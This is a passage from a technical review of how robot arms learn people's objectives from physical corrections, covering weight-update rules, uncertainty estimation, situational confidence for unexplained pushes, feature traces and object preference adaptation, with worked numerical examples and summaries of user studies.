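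Knowing which feature's weight changed also doesn't show whether the person was correcting a fault or expressing a preference. Losey and colleagues introduce the high mug as a matter of personal preference, but in describing their experiments they call it a risk, because the mug could break if it slipped. Someone worried about breakage and someone who just likes the mug low would push the same way and produce the same update.

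Keeping everything in one list also lets later preferences gradually undo a repair. Say the tilt weight is −0.3 after someone has corrected the spilling. The person then presses the mug lower six times, and each time the wrist turns enough to add 0.1 to the tilt feature. Under the all-at-once rule, each press raises the tilt weight by 0.05, so after six presses it is back at zero and the robot no longer avoids tilting the coffee. The one-at-a-time rule doesn't specifically protect repairs, but it would prevent this as long as the height changed more than the tilt on each press.

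### What the experiments found

Losey and colleagues first used simulations to check how much the shortcuts worsened the robot's performance. They simulated a point moving in a plane, a problem small enough for a slower method that keeps a probability for each possible objective. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot's motion was than the ideal, judged by the person's own objective. When the simulated person's behaviour matched the model's assumptions, the normalised regret was 0.55 for the slower method and 0.62 for the fast update.

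They also compared learning weights with adopting the bent path as the new plan. The robot that learned weights avoided a laptop on its own after four corrections. The other robot needed more, because each correction changed only part of its path.

Another simulation compared the two update rules. The simulated person wanted the mug closer to the table but tended to pull it towards their own body by accident. They corrected the all-at-once robot during 5.24 timesteps on average and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56, about a third fewer. The extra timesteps were spent undoing what the robot had learned from early slips. When the simulated person made no slips, the rules performed identically. The setup favoured the one-at-a-time rule because the person wanted to change only one feature.

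The study with 10 participants, described earlier, could not compare the rules, because each task had only one adjustable weight. But participants did rate the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.10 on a seven-point scale, against 1.70 for the robot with impedance control alone. Some of that gap was inevitable, because that robot couldn't learn and one of the survey items was about whether the robot had learned from the corrections.

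Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. They gave it 4.70 for how easy its response was to anticipate and gave the other robot 4.90, a difference that was not significant. One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot seemed to "fall into another mode". Someone who can't tell what the robot has learned will also find it hard to judge whether it needs another push.

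A second study, with 12 new participants, compared the two rules. The researchers told participants which rule the robot was using and how that rule worked. The robot then carried a cup to the table. In one task it carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and assigned weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
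| Height in the final plan | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
| Cup angle in the final plan | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

It is a little odd that the one-at-a-time rule gave mixed results in the task where only one feature was wrong, since the rule assumes that the person wants to change a single feature. Participants may have turned the cup while pressing it down. Whenever the angle changed more than the height, the robot would then have learned nothing about height, as it would have under the all-at-once rule. Losey and colleagues suggest that learning one feature at a time becomes more useful as the teaching gets more complicated, but with only two tasks, that remains a guess.

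Participants also felt that the one-at-a-time robot needed less undoing, though they didn't rate themselves as more successful at teaching it.

In both studies, the experimenters assigned the objective. They showed participants the robot's original path and the path it should follow, and the participants pushed the arm from one towards the other. This let the researchers measure errors exactly, but participants didn't have to notice for themselves that the coffee was about to spill or decide that they wanted the mug lower. All but one of the participants also had a technical background. The results are good evidence that the update can recover a known objective from real, clumsy pushes, but weaker evidence of how well it would work with corrections people choose themselves.

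### Keeping track of uncertainty

If a robot keeps only a single best guess for each weight, it has no measure of how much to trust each one. Suppose someone pushes the arm away from a laptop, which also moves it away from the nearby table. The robot may conclude that it should avoid both. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, Losey and O'Malley (2018) use this example to argue that the robot should be confident about the laptop but unsure about the table.

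Their method replaces the fixed $\alpha$ with the gain of a Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating something from noisy measurements. For a single feature, and ignoring the possibility that the person's wishes drift over time, the gain $K$ and the new uncertainty are

$$K=\frac{PH}{H^2P+N},\qquad P_{new}=(1-KH)\,P$$

$P$ is the robot's uncertainty about the weight, $N$ is the noise in people's corrections, and $H$ is how much the feature on the ideal path changes when the weight changes. In the earlier example, let $H$ and $N$ both be 1, and let $P$ be 1 for closeness to the table but only 0.01 for tilt. The gains are then 0.5 and about 0.01. The same clumsy push changes the closeness weight by 0.3 and the tilt weight by 0.002, so the slip has almost no effect.

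The drawback of this protection is that faults in weights the designer felt sure about would be among the hardest to fix through physical corrections. If the designer set the tilt weight badly but gave it an uncertainty of 0.01, even a large, deliberate correction would barely change the weight, and the person would have to level the mug again and again.

Losey and O'Malley's robot also uses its uncertainty to choose what to practise, picking starting positions or virtual scenes in which a correction would be informative. A scene with a laptop far from the planned path is a poor choice, because small corrections to the path don't change how close the arm comes to the laptop. Once people have stopped correcting it, the robot can plan cautiously by considering weights one standard deviation on either side of its best guess and preparing for the worst of them.

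In the simulations, the robot learned faster with the filter than with a fixed learning rate, and faster still when it could choose its practice scenes. No real people took part, and the simulated person was deliberately imperfect and corrected only the worst point on each path.

### Ignoring how hard the person pushed

A harder push teaches the robot more, so people can overcorrect. Suppose the mug is 10 centimetres too high. A correction that lowers it by 15 centimetres leaves it 5 centimetres too low, which is still an improvement. Once the mug is only 2 centimetres too high, lowering it by more than 4 centimetres increases the error. In *Learning From Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues identify this shrinking margin as a weakness of methods that use the size of a correction.

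The researchers assume only that a push points in a direction that would improve the motion. Half of all possible pushes meet this condition, no matter how close the robot already is to what the person wants. Each push rules out the weights under which it would have made the motion worse, and the robot picks its next guess from those that remain. They prove that the guesses converge on the true objective if the assumption holds. They tested the method in two games with human players and on a real quadrotor, and report that it succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections than existing methods.

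A push in the wrong direction could rule out the correct weights. Jin and colleagues let the robot average several corrections before each update, so only the average has to point the right way. Averaging helps with random slips but not with a person who consistently pulls the mug towards themselves.

Ignoring the force may also lose useful information. Pang and colleagues had eight participants correct staged errors and found that the force people used differed between most types of error. But force was a poor measure of how serious an error was, because people sometimes pushed harder on a flawless run than on one that would have failed.

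### Training the update rule in advance

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, leave the person free to make mistakes and change the update rule to cope with them. They ask when an update brings the robot closer to the true weights $\theta^*$. With $e=\theta^*-\theta$ as the current error and $\tilde g$ as the direction and size of the update before the learning rate, the condition is

$$\alpha^2\|\tilde g\|^2-2\alpha\,(e\cdot\tilde g)<0$$

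If a single weight is 0.4 too low, any increase of less than 0.8 brings it closer to the correct value. A larger increase leaves it further off than before.

The original update $g$ fails this test for many clumsy pushes. Mehta and colleagues add a correction $\hat g$, so that the new update is $\tilde g=g+\hat g$, and train a neural network to produce the correction before the robot interacts with anyone. The training data come from simulated people. The designer lists objectives that people are likely to have and supplies a model of how noisily they push, and the network learns to make the new update pass the test for as many simulated pushes as possible.

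Twelve people then taught a robot arm to carry a cup past a plate and a pitcher. They spent less time correcting the arm with StROL than with the one-at-a-time rule or a rule that ignores corrections unrelated to any known feature, and the arm ended up closer to the assigned objective. With the two older rules, some participants gave up after a few corrections.

Much of StROL's advantage depends on how well the designer anticipates what people want. When simulated people wanted things outside the expected range, it did no better than the older rules. Mehta and colleagues also warn that too strong a learned correction can stop people from teaching the robot anything the designer didn't anticipate, so they limit the correction to the size of the original update. StROL is therefore better suited to common requests than to the unusual preferences of one person or place.

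### Learning without a list of weights

Replanning after every push also limits the original method. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, say that it works only for simple tasks with a few features, because planning a more complicated motion takes more than a second. Their alternative skips the objective and directly adjusts the trajectory's parameters, which takes less than a millisecond. But the designer has to decide in advance how the trajectory may vary, and if that choice is badly wrong, methods that don't learn eventually do better.

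In 2025, Pang and colleagues also dropped the weights. Their robot represents a task as how much of its time it should spend in different positions or at different angles, which it learns from demonstrations. Each correction adds the path bent by the push as a good example. They also tried adding a bad example, either the motion before the push or the motion the robot had planned next. In a cup-carrying test with one demonstration and four corrections, the versions with bad examples reduced the error in the filled cup's angle by nearly half compared with demonstrations alone, and did about 20% better than the version that used only the bent path.

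The weight update works similarly, because it subtracts the features of the robot's own plan. Both methods go wrong if the plan was fine. Pang and colleagues found no significant difference in how long people spent correcting error-free and flawed runs, possibly because participants had come to expect errors. A robot that treats what it was doing before each push as a bad example would learn from the error-free runs to avoid correct behaviour.

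Two 2026 methods discussed earlier also move away from adjusting weights after a push. Wang and Fitzgerald's method uses scores for each state, and Ngui, McBeth and Amato's method uses edits to the scene.

A robot that relies on weights can adjust only the ones it has. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) gives the example of a person who keeps straightening a cup, a correction that none of the robot's features explains. Under the ordinary update, the robot changes the weight it gives to distance from the table and starts to swing back and forth. The paper proposes that the robot estimate how well its features explain each push and learn less when they explain it badly.

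## Recognising a correction the robot's model cannot explain

Suppose the robot can measure only the mug's height above the table. The mug is tipping, so the person twists the gripper upright, which also lifts the mug a few centimetres. The robot has no feature for tilt, so the only difference it finds between its planned path and the corrected one is in height.

If closeness to the table has dropped by 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.5, the plain update lowers the closeness weight by 0.1. The robot then carries the mug higher but still tips it. The person levels it again, perhaps pulling the gripper down this time, and the weight goes back up. Andreea Bobu and four co-authors describe this swinging in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*.

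This behaviour occurs when the robot's model is misspecified, meaning that no objective it can represent matches what the person wants. A designer could add tilt to the list, but something else would still be missing. Bobu and colleagues give the examples of a user's personal possessions and of fragile objects, which a robot can't handle with care if it has no model of fragility. They also warn that a robot that keeps enlarging its model to fit new data may overfit to the most recent data. They propose instead that the robot detect when its model can't explain a push.

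### Why doubt about the weights does not help

A robot that keeps a probability for every candidate objective can still become confident on poor evidence, because Bayes' rule always divides 100% among the candidates on the list. Suppose the robot considers only two, that the person wants the mug higher or that they want it lower. A twist of the wrist is an unlikely way to ask for either, so suppose its probability is 0.004 under the first and 0.001 under the second. Starting from 50%, the robot's belief that the person wants the mug higher rises to 80% after one twist and to about 98% after three. The update uses only the ratio between the two probabilities, so the robot's confidence doesn't reflect how low both of them were.

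*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) showed this effect with a remotely controlled arm in simulation. The robot knew two possible goals, and the researchers steered it along the best path to a third. Its belief in one of the two known goals quickly rose to 1. A system that shared control according to that belief would have taken all control from the person and moved the arm to the wrong place.

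The Kalman filter that Losey and O'Malley used for corrections has the same weakness. In the formula given earlier, the new uncertainty about a weight doesn't depend on which way the person pushed, so the robot becomes surer of a weight even when nobody was trying to correct it. With all the constants set to 1, the uncertainty about height falls from 1 to 0.5 after one push and to 0.33 after two, even if both pushes were meant to correct tilt.

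### Treating confidence as something to estimate

The model of a noisily rational person has a constant, $\beta$, that says how reliably people choose the better option. For a push $u_H$ that bends the robot's plan into $\xi_H$, the model is

$$P(u_H\mid\xi_R;\theta,\beta)\propto e^{\beta\left(R(\xi_H;\theta)-\lambda\|u_H\|^2\right)}$$

where $\lambda$ again sets how much the person minds the effort. At $\beta=0$ every push is equally likely, and at very high values the person almost always picks the best one. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights and call it the robot's situational confidence. They took the idea from research on predicting how pedestrians move, in which a robot trusts its predictions less when people walk in ways its model considers unlikely.

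$\beta$ will be high for any set of weights that explains the push, and low for all sets if none does. When $\beta$ is zero, the robot treats the push as a random disturbance and learns nothing from it.

The size of $\beta$ has no meaning by itself. Doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ would leave the predicted trajectories unchanged, so the researchers fix the overall size of the weights before comparing values of $\beta$.

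### Comparing the push with the smallest one that would do

Estimating $\beta$ and all the weights together is too slow to do while the arm is moving. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) introduced a shortcut that the 2020 paper keeps, which is to assume that the person first decides what feature values the new path should have and then chooses a push that produces them. The robot can then judge the push without knowing the weights, by checking whether an easier push would have produced the same feature values.

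When someone pushes, the robot bends its plan as before and calculates the features of the bent path. It then searches for the smallest push, $u_H^*$, that would have produced the same feature values. If the person pressed straight down and the mug ended up lower, their push and $u_H^*$ will be nearly identical. If the person pushed mostly sideways and the mug dropped a little, a much smaller push would have lowered it just as far, so lowering it was probably not the aim.

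After an approximation that removes another difficult integral, the part of the log-probability that depends on $\beta$ is

$$\frac{k}{2}\ln\beta-\beta\lambda\left(\|u_H\|^2-\|u_H^*\|^2\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Setting the derivative to zero gives the estimate:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u_H\|^2-\|u_H^*\|^2\right)}$$

In an invented example, $k$ is 3, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the squared size of the push is 100. In the first case, the person presses the mug down at a slight angle, and the smallest push that would lower it by the same amount has a squared size of 95. The estimate is $3/(0.2\times5)$, or 3. In the second case, the person twists the gripper to level the mug and lifts it slightly while doing so. The smallest push that would lift it by the same amount has a squared size of 20, so the estimate is $3/(0.2\times80)$, or about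 0.19.

Under this formula, a hurried shove could look less well explained than a gentle push in the same direction. If a feature changes in proportion to the push, pushing twice as hard at the same angle quadruples both squared sizes. The first case then becomes 400 against 380, and the estimate drops from 3 to 0.75. This is awkward because people are likely to shove hardest when something is about to go wrong.

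### Learning less from an unexplained push

To use the estimate, the robot has to know which values of $\hat\beta$ are normal. Bobu and colleagues introduced a variable $E$ that is 1 if the robot's features can explain the push and 0 if they can't. They told people what to correct, so they knew the value of $E$ for each push they recorded. They then fitted one curve to the values of $\hat\beta$ for explained pushes and another to those for unexplained pushes. People often change several features by accident, so the researchers estimated $\hat\beta$ and fitted the curves separately for each feature.

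For a new push, the robot starts with even odds and uses the curves to work out how likely it is that the push was explained. It also takes into account how the features changed. An explained push should lead to a path that scores well under the person's weights, while an unexplained one should scatter the features randomly around those of the robot's own plan. Combining the two gives a probability $p$ that the push was explained, and the update becomes

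$$\hat\theta^{t+1}=\hat\theta^t+\alpha\,p\,\Delta\Phi^t$$

When $p$ is 1, this is the original rule. If $p$ is 0.05 for the twist that levelled the mug, the closeness weight falls by 0.005 instead of 0.1, and the robot barely changes its height. The rule closely resembles the earlier precaution against bumps, which scaled the update by the probability that a push was deliberate, but here the robot estimates the probability from how efficient the push was.

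In the full method, $p$ depends on the new weights, so the robot has to solve the equation numerically. The designer also has to choose a value for how widely the features of unexplained pushes scatter. If that value is much too high or much too low, $p$ goes to 1 and the robot learns from every push again. Bobu and colleagues set it using their recorded pushes and say they can't yet do this automatically.

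### Tests with demonstrations

The researchers first tried situational confidence on demonstrations, where the robot can do the full calculation afterwards. Twelve people guided the robot's arm, which held a cup of coffee, from a high shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency of motion, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights and nine levels of $\beta$, from 0.01 to 100.

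When participants had to keep the coffee away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct weights. The other two came too close to the laptop. With all 12 combined, the robot still identified the right weights, but the most likely $\beta$ was about 1, compared with 100 for one of the good demonstrations alone.

When people had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had no feature that matched this goal. As it should have, it spread probability almost evenly over all the weights and concentrated it on the lowest levels of $\beta$.

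Confidence could also be low when the robot did have the right feature. Asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually. The designer's definition of "close to the table" wasn't what they had in mind. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the ideal motion was to lower the cup at once and then move it along the surface. A single ordinary demonstration looked noisy by that measure and didn't clearly favour any one set of weights, although all 12 demonstrations together gave the right answer.

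### Tests with physical corrections

Twelve more people each pushed a moving robot arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. They could intervene only once per run, and the arm didn't learn anything. The researchers analysed the recordings afterwards, so they could add the corrected feature to the robot's list or leave it out, making the same push one that the robot's model could or could not explain.

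The estimated confidence was significantly higher when the robot had the feature (p = 0.0017). It was close to zero for unexplained pushes and varied widely for explained ones, because some people corrected the arm more precisely than others. Even the unexplained pushes noticeably changed features that the robot did have, so a robot using the plain update would have learned the wrong things from them. The curves for judging new pushes also came from these recordings.

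In the main user study, a separate group of 12 people corrected a robot arm that learned as it moved. In each of four tasks, the arm took a cup from the participant and put it down on the table. It carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each error, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Each participant used both the plain update and the version that estimated confidence, in random order and without knowing how either worked. The researchers showed participants the faulty path and the desired one, gave them a practice round and then recorded two rounds.

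They measured regret as the difference in features between the robot's path and the ideal one. They also measured how far the weights travelled during learning, since a robot that keeps learning and unlearning false lessons moves its weights a long way.

| Measure | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower when estimating confidence (p = 0.001) |
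| Distance the weights travelled | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter when estimating confidence (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the version that estimated confidence. (The paper gives F(1,7) = 9.15 and p = 0.0046 for this result, but that F value corresponds to a p of about 0.02, which is still significant.) Participants did not feel that the robot understood the task any better or completed it more successfully.

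That makes sense, because neither version could learn to level a cup without a feature for its angle. The lower regret presumably came from leaving the rest of the motion alone. This is a modest improvement for someone holding a tipping mug upright. The robot no longer drifts up and down, but the mug tips again when the person lets go, as it did under impedance control.

The conditions were also favourable, because the curves came from the same kind of arm and the same kinds of correction, and the objects stayed in the same places. It's unclear whether the curves would be accurate in a different kitchen or for someone who pushes very differently.

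### When the wrong explanation fits

The most serious failure came in another demonstration test, in which participants again kept the cup away from their bodies but began from a different starting position. Some of their paths also stayed well clear of the laptop. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for the person's body, and it inferred with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop.

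Other participants took the shortest path that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations correctly produced low confidence. With all 12 combined, confidence stayed low overall but leaned slightly towards the laptop. Varied examples therefore helped, but only because some people happened to move in a way that separated the two features.

A single push may not separate them at all. If the person and the laptop are on the same side of the arm, a push away from the person's chest is also close to the smallest push that would take the arm away from the laptop. The estimated $\beta$ is then high, and the robot learns the wrong lesson at nearly full strength. (Moving objects around the scene, as Ngui and colleagues propose, is one way to separate such features.)

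The problem gets worse as the robot's model becomes richer. If the model has a hundred features, or uses a neural network instead of a list of features, a given push will nearly always be efficient under some objective. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem and expect such robots to need many varied examples, because a wrong explanation that fits one example is unlikely to fit them all. But a person correcting a robot as it delivers coffee may give only two or three pushes, all in the same kitchen.

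High confidence doesn't rule out a fault either. The robot with the faulty wrist sensor, described earlier, would be highly confident in its false lesson about tilt, because it has a feature for tilt and twisting the wrist is the most efficient way to change the measured tilt. The experiments couldn't reveal this kind of error, because the researchers assumed that the robot knew where everything was.

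### What low confidence does not show

Suppose the robot estimates a $\beta$ of 0.19 for a push on the arm carrying the mug. The person may have a preference that the robot has no feature for, such as keeping the coffee away from a newspaper, or may be correcting a fault that it has no feature for, such as tipping. They may want the mug lower, which the robot could have learned, but be pushing at an awkward angle from a chair. Or they may have knocked the arm with an elbow.

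The newspaper and the tipping mug require a new feature, while the awkward press calls for an ordinary update. The method learns little from all four cases, which is right for the elbow but wastes useful information in the other three. In 2018, Bobu and colleagues wrote that someone who pushes inefficiently probably meant to correct "something else (or possibly nothing at all)".

They also acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people push. Zurek and colleagues report a similar limit for remote control, where a very clumsy operator heading for a known goal might seem to be attempting something new. The model can also be wrong about when people push. In the shape-sorting study by Wang and colleagues, this depended on how good the robot was.

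How the robot should respond to an unexplained push depends on which mistake would be worse. For tasks that people and robots do together, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot stop and ask when its confidence is low under every set of weights. For an assistive robot working close to someone, they say it may be appropriate to dismiss the push and carry on. That would be a poor choice for a tipping mug, because a robot without a feature for tilt would dismiss the push meant to stop the spill.

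### Later tests of the idea

Zurek and colleagues used the robot's confidence to divide control of the arm between the person and the robot. When $\beta$ is 1 or less, the person has full control. Above that, the person's share is $1/\beta$, so at a $\beta$ of 4 the robot supplies three quarters of the motion. Eleven people steered a simulated arm with a keyboard, because the pandemic ruled out tests on a real one. When they pursued a goal outside the robot's known set, they made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys with this system than with an older one that always assumed one of its known goals was right. They did about as well as with no help at all. When they pursued a known goal, the two systems performed about equally well.

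Designers supplied the features in these studies, but a robot can also learn features from data, and learned features can stop working in a new place. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds on confidence estimation to address this. The robot examines physical corrections near an object, such as a laptop, to infer how its learned features relate to that object. This is meant to distinguish a learned feature that fails in the new setting from a feature that is missing. Either problem would leave a push unexplained, but the robot may be able to adapt a feature that failed instead of learning a new one.

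Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, replace the single $\beta$ with one for each feature:

$$P(\xi\mid\theta,\beta)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\Phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

A person may consistently show how upright to hold a mug but pay little attention to its distance from a laptop. Because $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ appear only as a product, the demonstrations can't show whether the person didn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it. The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person which one is unclear, and asks for more examples.

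Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations raised its normalised reward by 0.021. Demonstrations lowered it by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot had shown its current motion. The differences were significant, but the robot always named the correct feature by design, so the study tested the value of asking. The researchers tested detection only in simulation. Their method also assumes that the robot already has every relevant feature on its list, and it needs several demonstrations to measure how much a feature varies, so it does not suit a robot that lacks the relevant feature and has felt only one push on a mug.

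*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) considers robots that use vision-language models, neural networks trained on images and text, to guess what a person wants. These models can cover far more goals than a fixed list, but their top guess often switches back and forth. Even a model that usually guesses right may be badly calibrated, with confidence just as high for its wrong guesses.

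*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) points out that a robot's model can be wrong even when no feature is missing. The model may include an irrelevant feature, or track the right thing at the wrong level, such as one laptop when the person is worried about all electronics. Situational confidence is best suited to finding missing features. An irrelevant feature could even raise situational confidence, because the robot would have one more way to explain a push.

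These 2026 methods rely on demonstrations, language or guesses about intent, so the 2020 experiments are still the more direct evidence about physical pushes. Those experiments support having the robot learn less when its confidence is low, but low confidence doesn't identify the missing feature. Statisticians face the same difficulty when a model fails a comparison with real data. According to *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025), one standard check of this kind may offer little guidance on how to build a better model. For a robot, that guidance has to come from the person, who can, for example, demonstrate the missing feature in a separate motion.

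## Learning a preference the robot could not represent

A robot that has recognised a gap in its model still has to fill it. Suppose someone keeps pulling the arm away from the laptop, but the robot can measure only the mug's height and tilt. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) had people teach the missing feature separately. Demonstrations of the whole task would have mixed it with everything else the person cares about, including the mug's height and tilt and the quickest way to the table.

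### Teaching one feature at a time

The person does this with feature traces, which are motions that start where the missing feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, they hold the gripper over the middle of the laptop and move it outwards until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in several directions and from different heights, because the robot would learn little about the right side from traces that all ran to the left. To teach tilt, they would start each trace with the cup, preferably empty, tipped over and finish with it upright.

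A small neural network then learns to give every state a value $\phi$ between 0 and 1. It learns from pairs of states on the same trace, where the earlier state $s$ should have a higher value than the later state $s'$:

$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}$$

The formula tolerates an unsteady hand, since it treats a brief slip back towards the laptop as unlikely but possible.

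These pairs fix only the order of the values along each trace. One trace could run from 0.9 to 0.6 and another from 0.4 to 0.1, even though both began over the laptop. The method therefore also pairs the starts of different traces with each other, does the same for the ends, and trains the network to give both states in each of these new pairs the same value. Ten traces of 39 states, the average length in the researchers' data, give 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 equal ones. That is a lot of training data from ten short motions, although pairs from the same trace contain much of the same information.

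The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then returns to the push it couldn't explain and applies the ordinary update. If that push lowered the total closeness to the laptop by 0.6 and the learning rate is 0.5, the new weight is −0.3, and the robot plans a path around the laptop. The robot uses the traces to learn what to measure and the push to learn whether the person wants more or less of it.

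In this version, the robot asks for traces when a push has low situational confidence. A longer account, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), adds a version without corrections, in which the person teaches every feature separately and then demonstrates how to combine them.

### How well people teach features

Bobu and colleagues first provided the traces themselves, using a real arm. They compared the learned features with the true ones at 10,000 states across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Ten traces were enough to reproduce most of the six features well, including the cup's uprightness and its distance from the table. The learned version of the hardest feature, which penalised passing between two objects, had only roughly the right shape.

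The network's full input covered the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the gripper. When the researchers trained it on all of this, it picked up accidental correlations, so they gave it only the positions or only the orientations. Someone therefore had to know in advance that uprightness depends on orientation.

The researchers also compared their method with a network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. That network had access to the known features, and its demonstrations contained more recorded states than the traces did. The reward built from the separately taught feature was still closer to the true reward, regardless of how many traces or demonstrations each method received.

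Because of the pandemic, the user study ran in a simulator, where 12 people dragged the arm with a mouse cursor. After practicing, they gave ten traces for each of three features: distance from the table, closeness to the laptop, and closeness to a person, which counted for more in front of the person than at their side. The participants' features had far lower errors than an untrained network and were not significantly different from the experts' (p = 0.096), though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Rewards built from the participants' features also beat the demonstration method, even though that method used expert demonstrations from the real arm. Experts supplied the corrections that set the weights in those rewards.

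The participants, who all had technical backgrounds, had an easier task than someone using the robot at home would. The researchers told them which feature to teach and showed it to them in three dimensions. Someone who has just pulled the arm away from a laptop has to work out what bothered them and then think of a motion that isolates it. Bobu and colleagues say people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort, and constraints with a sharp boundary could be cumbersome to teach.

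Traces also carry a practical risk, because the person must move the arm into the states it should avoid. Ngui and colleagues use a virtual arm in extended reality to avoid this risk.

### Learning the reward without naming features

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey use a neural network to score states directly, and the robot adds up the scores along a trajectory. The person does not have to isolate anything. The network can use known features as extra inputs but doesn't need them.

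To learn what is good, the network also needs examples of what is worse, and people rarely provide those. The method makes them by altering the person's own motion:

$$\hat\xi=\xi+M\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is random noise, and the matrix $M$ spreads it along the path so that the altered motion bends smoothly. The network trains until it scores the person's motion above the altered versions. A correction $\xi_c$ must also score above $\xi_r$, the piece of the robot's motion that it replaced, so the loss for a correction has two parts:

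$$-\log\frac{e^{R(\xi_c)}}{e^{R(\xi_c)}+e^{R(\xi_r)}}\;-\;\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{e^{R(\xi_c)}}{e^{R(\xi_c)}+e^{R(\hat\xi_c)}}\right]$$

If the network scores the correction 1.5 and the replaced motion 0.5, it gives a 73% probability that the correction was better, and the first part of the loss is 0.31. Widening the gap between the scores to 3 points raises the probability to 95% and cuts that part of the loss to 0.05.

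The first comparison assumes only that the person improved the motion. The second assumes that the correction was better than similar motions, which may not be true of a hurried rescue.

Demonstrations and rankings train the same network through similar comparisons. The robot actually trains three such networks and averages their scores. When the networks give conflicting scores for two motions, the robot can show both to the person and ask which is better. It then plans by optimisation, because learning by trial and error would be slow and possibly unsafe next to a person.

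Fifteen people tested Mehta and Losey's system on a real robot arm, five on each of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping the arm away from the user, and scooping and pouring with a cup. Each person taught the same task to this system and three others, using six inputs for each. Mehta and Losey's system received two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. Its motions had lower regret than those of two of the other systems on every task. They had lower regret than those of the third, which copies the person's actions directly, only when the task was to stay away from the user. Participants rated Mehta and Losey's system the best learner but didn't find it significantly easier to teach. Because it learned from all three kinds of input, the study doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

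Mehta and Losey also compared their method with one based on feature traces, using simulated people and a real robot arm. When the robot already knew every relevant feature, their method did worse on two of the three tasks and no better on the third. When a feature was missing, their method had lower regret on all three, even though the other method received ten extra traces for each missing feature.

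This seems to contradict Bobu and colleagues' finding that learning the feature first works better. The two teams used different networks and tests, and each was testing its own method. Bobu and colleagues checked rewards across the arm's whole reach and planned paths between 100 random pairs of starts and goals. Mehta and Losey measured the robot's motion on the task that the simulated people were teaching. The results may differ because a flexible network can do well on the taught task without learning anything that holds elsewhere. The next method's experiments support that explanation.

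### Teaching the robot how to treat an object

Shek and colleagues wanted a robot to adapt after one push, which provides too little data to train a new network. Their method, Object Preference Adaptation, starts with a policy already trained on the ways objects can influence a motion. The robot then only has to learn from the push how to treat the particular objects around it.

The policy represents the scene as a graph, with a node for the robot and one for each object, and a link from every object to the robot. Each link contributes a pull or a push, and the sum sets the direction of travel:

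$$\hat v=\frac{\sum_i e_i}{\left\|\sum_i e_i\right\|},\qquad e_i=f(b_i,c_i)$$

The values $b_i$ describe how far away object $i$ is relative to its size, in which direction it lies, and whether it is on the way to the goal. The preference values $c_i$ describe how the robot should treat that object. The same network $f$ turns $b_i$ and $c_i$ into a force for every object. In an invented example, the goal pulls the arm straight ahead with a force of 1, and a laptop on the right pushes it to the left with a force of 0.5. The arm then heads about 27 degrees to the left of the goal.

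A second network handles orientation in a similar way. An object can have no effect on how the robot holds an item, or it can set the item's orientation relative to the object's own. For instance, the robot might need to turn a bowl so that its barcode faces a scanner. The method treats the start and the goal as imaginary objects with their own orientations, so the robot can learn to keep a cup upright even with nothing nearby.

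The initial training requires no human examples. In his 2022 master's thesis on the method, Shek describes generating 3,000 artificial trajectories for each network. For position, the program treats the path as an elastic band between start and goal, with some objects attracting the band and others repelling it. For orientation, it creates some objects that the robot should ignore and others whose orientation it should match. Training took 12 minutes per network on a laptop's graphics processor.

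After a push, the robot freezes the weights of both networks and changes only the preference values. In Shek's version, each object has six numbers: one for attraction or repulsion, one for whether its orientation matters, and four that describe the rotation relative to it. A new object starts halfway between attracting and repelling, where it has roughly no effect. A few steps of gradient descent then move its values towards ones that explain the push. This took less than half a second, or one to two seconds when the robot tried several starting points to avoid getting stuck on a wrong rotation.

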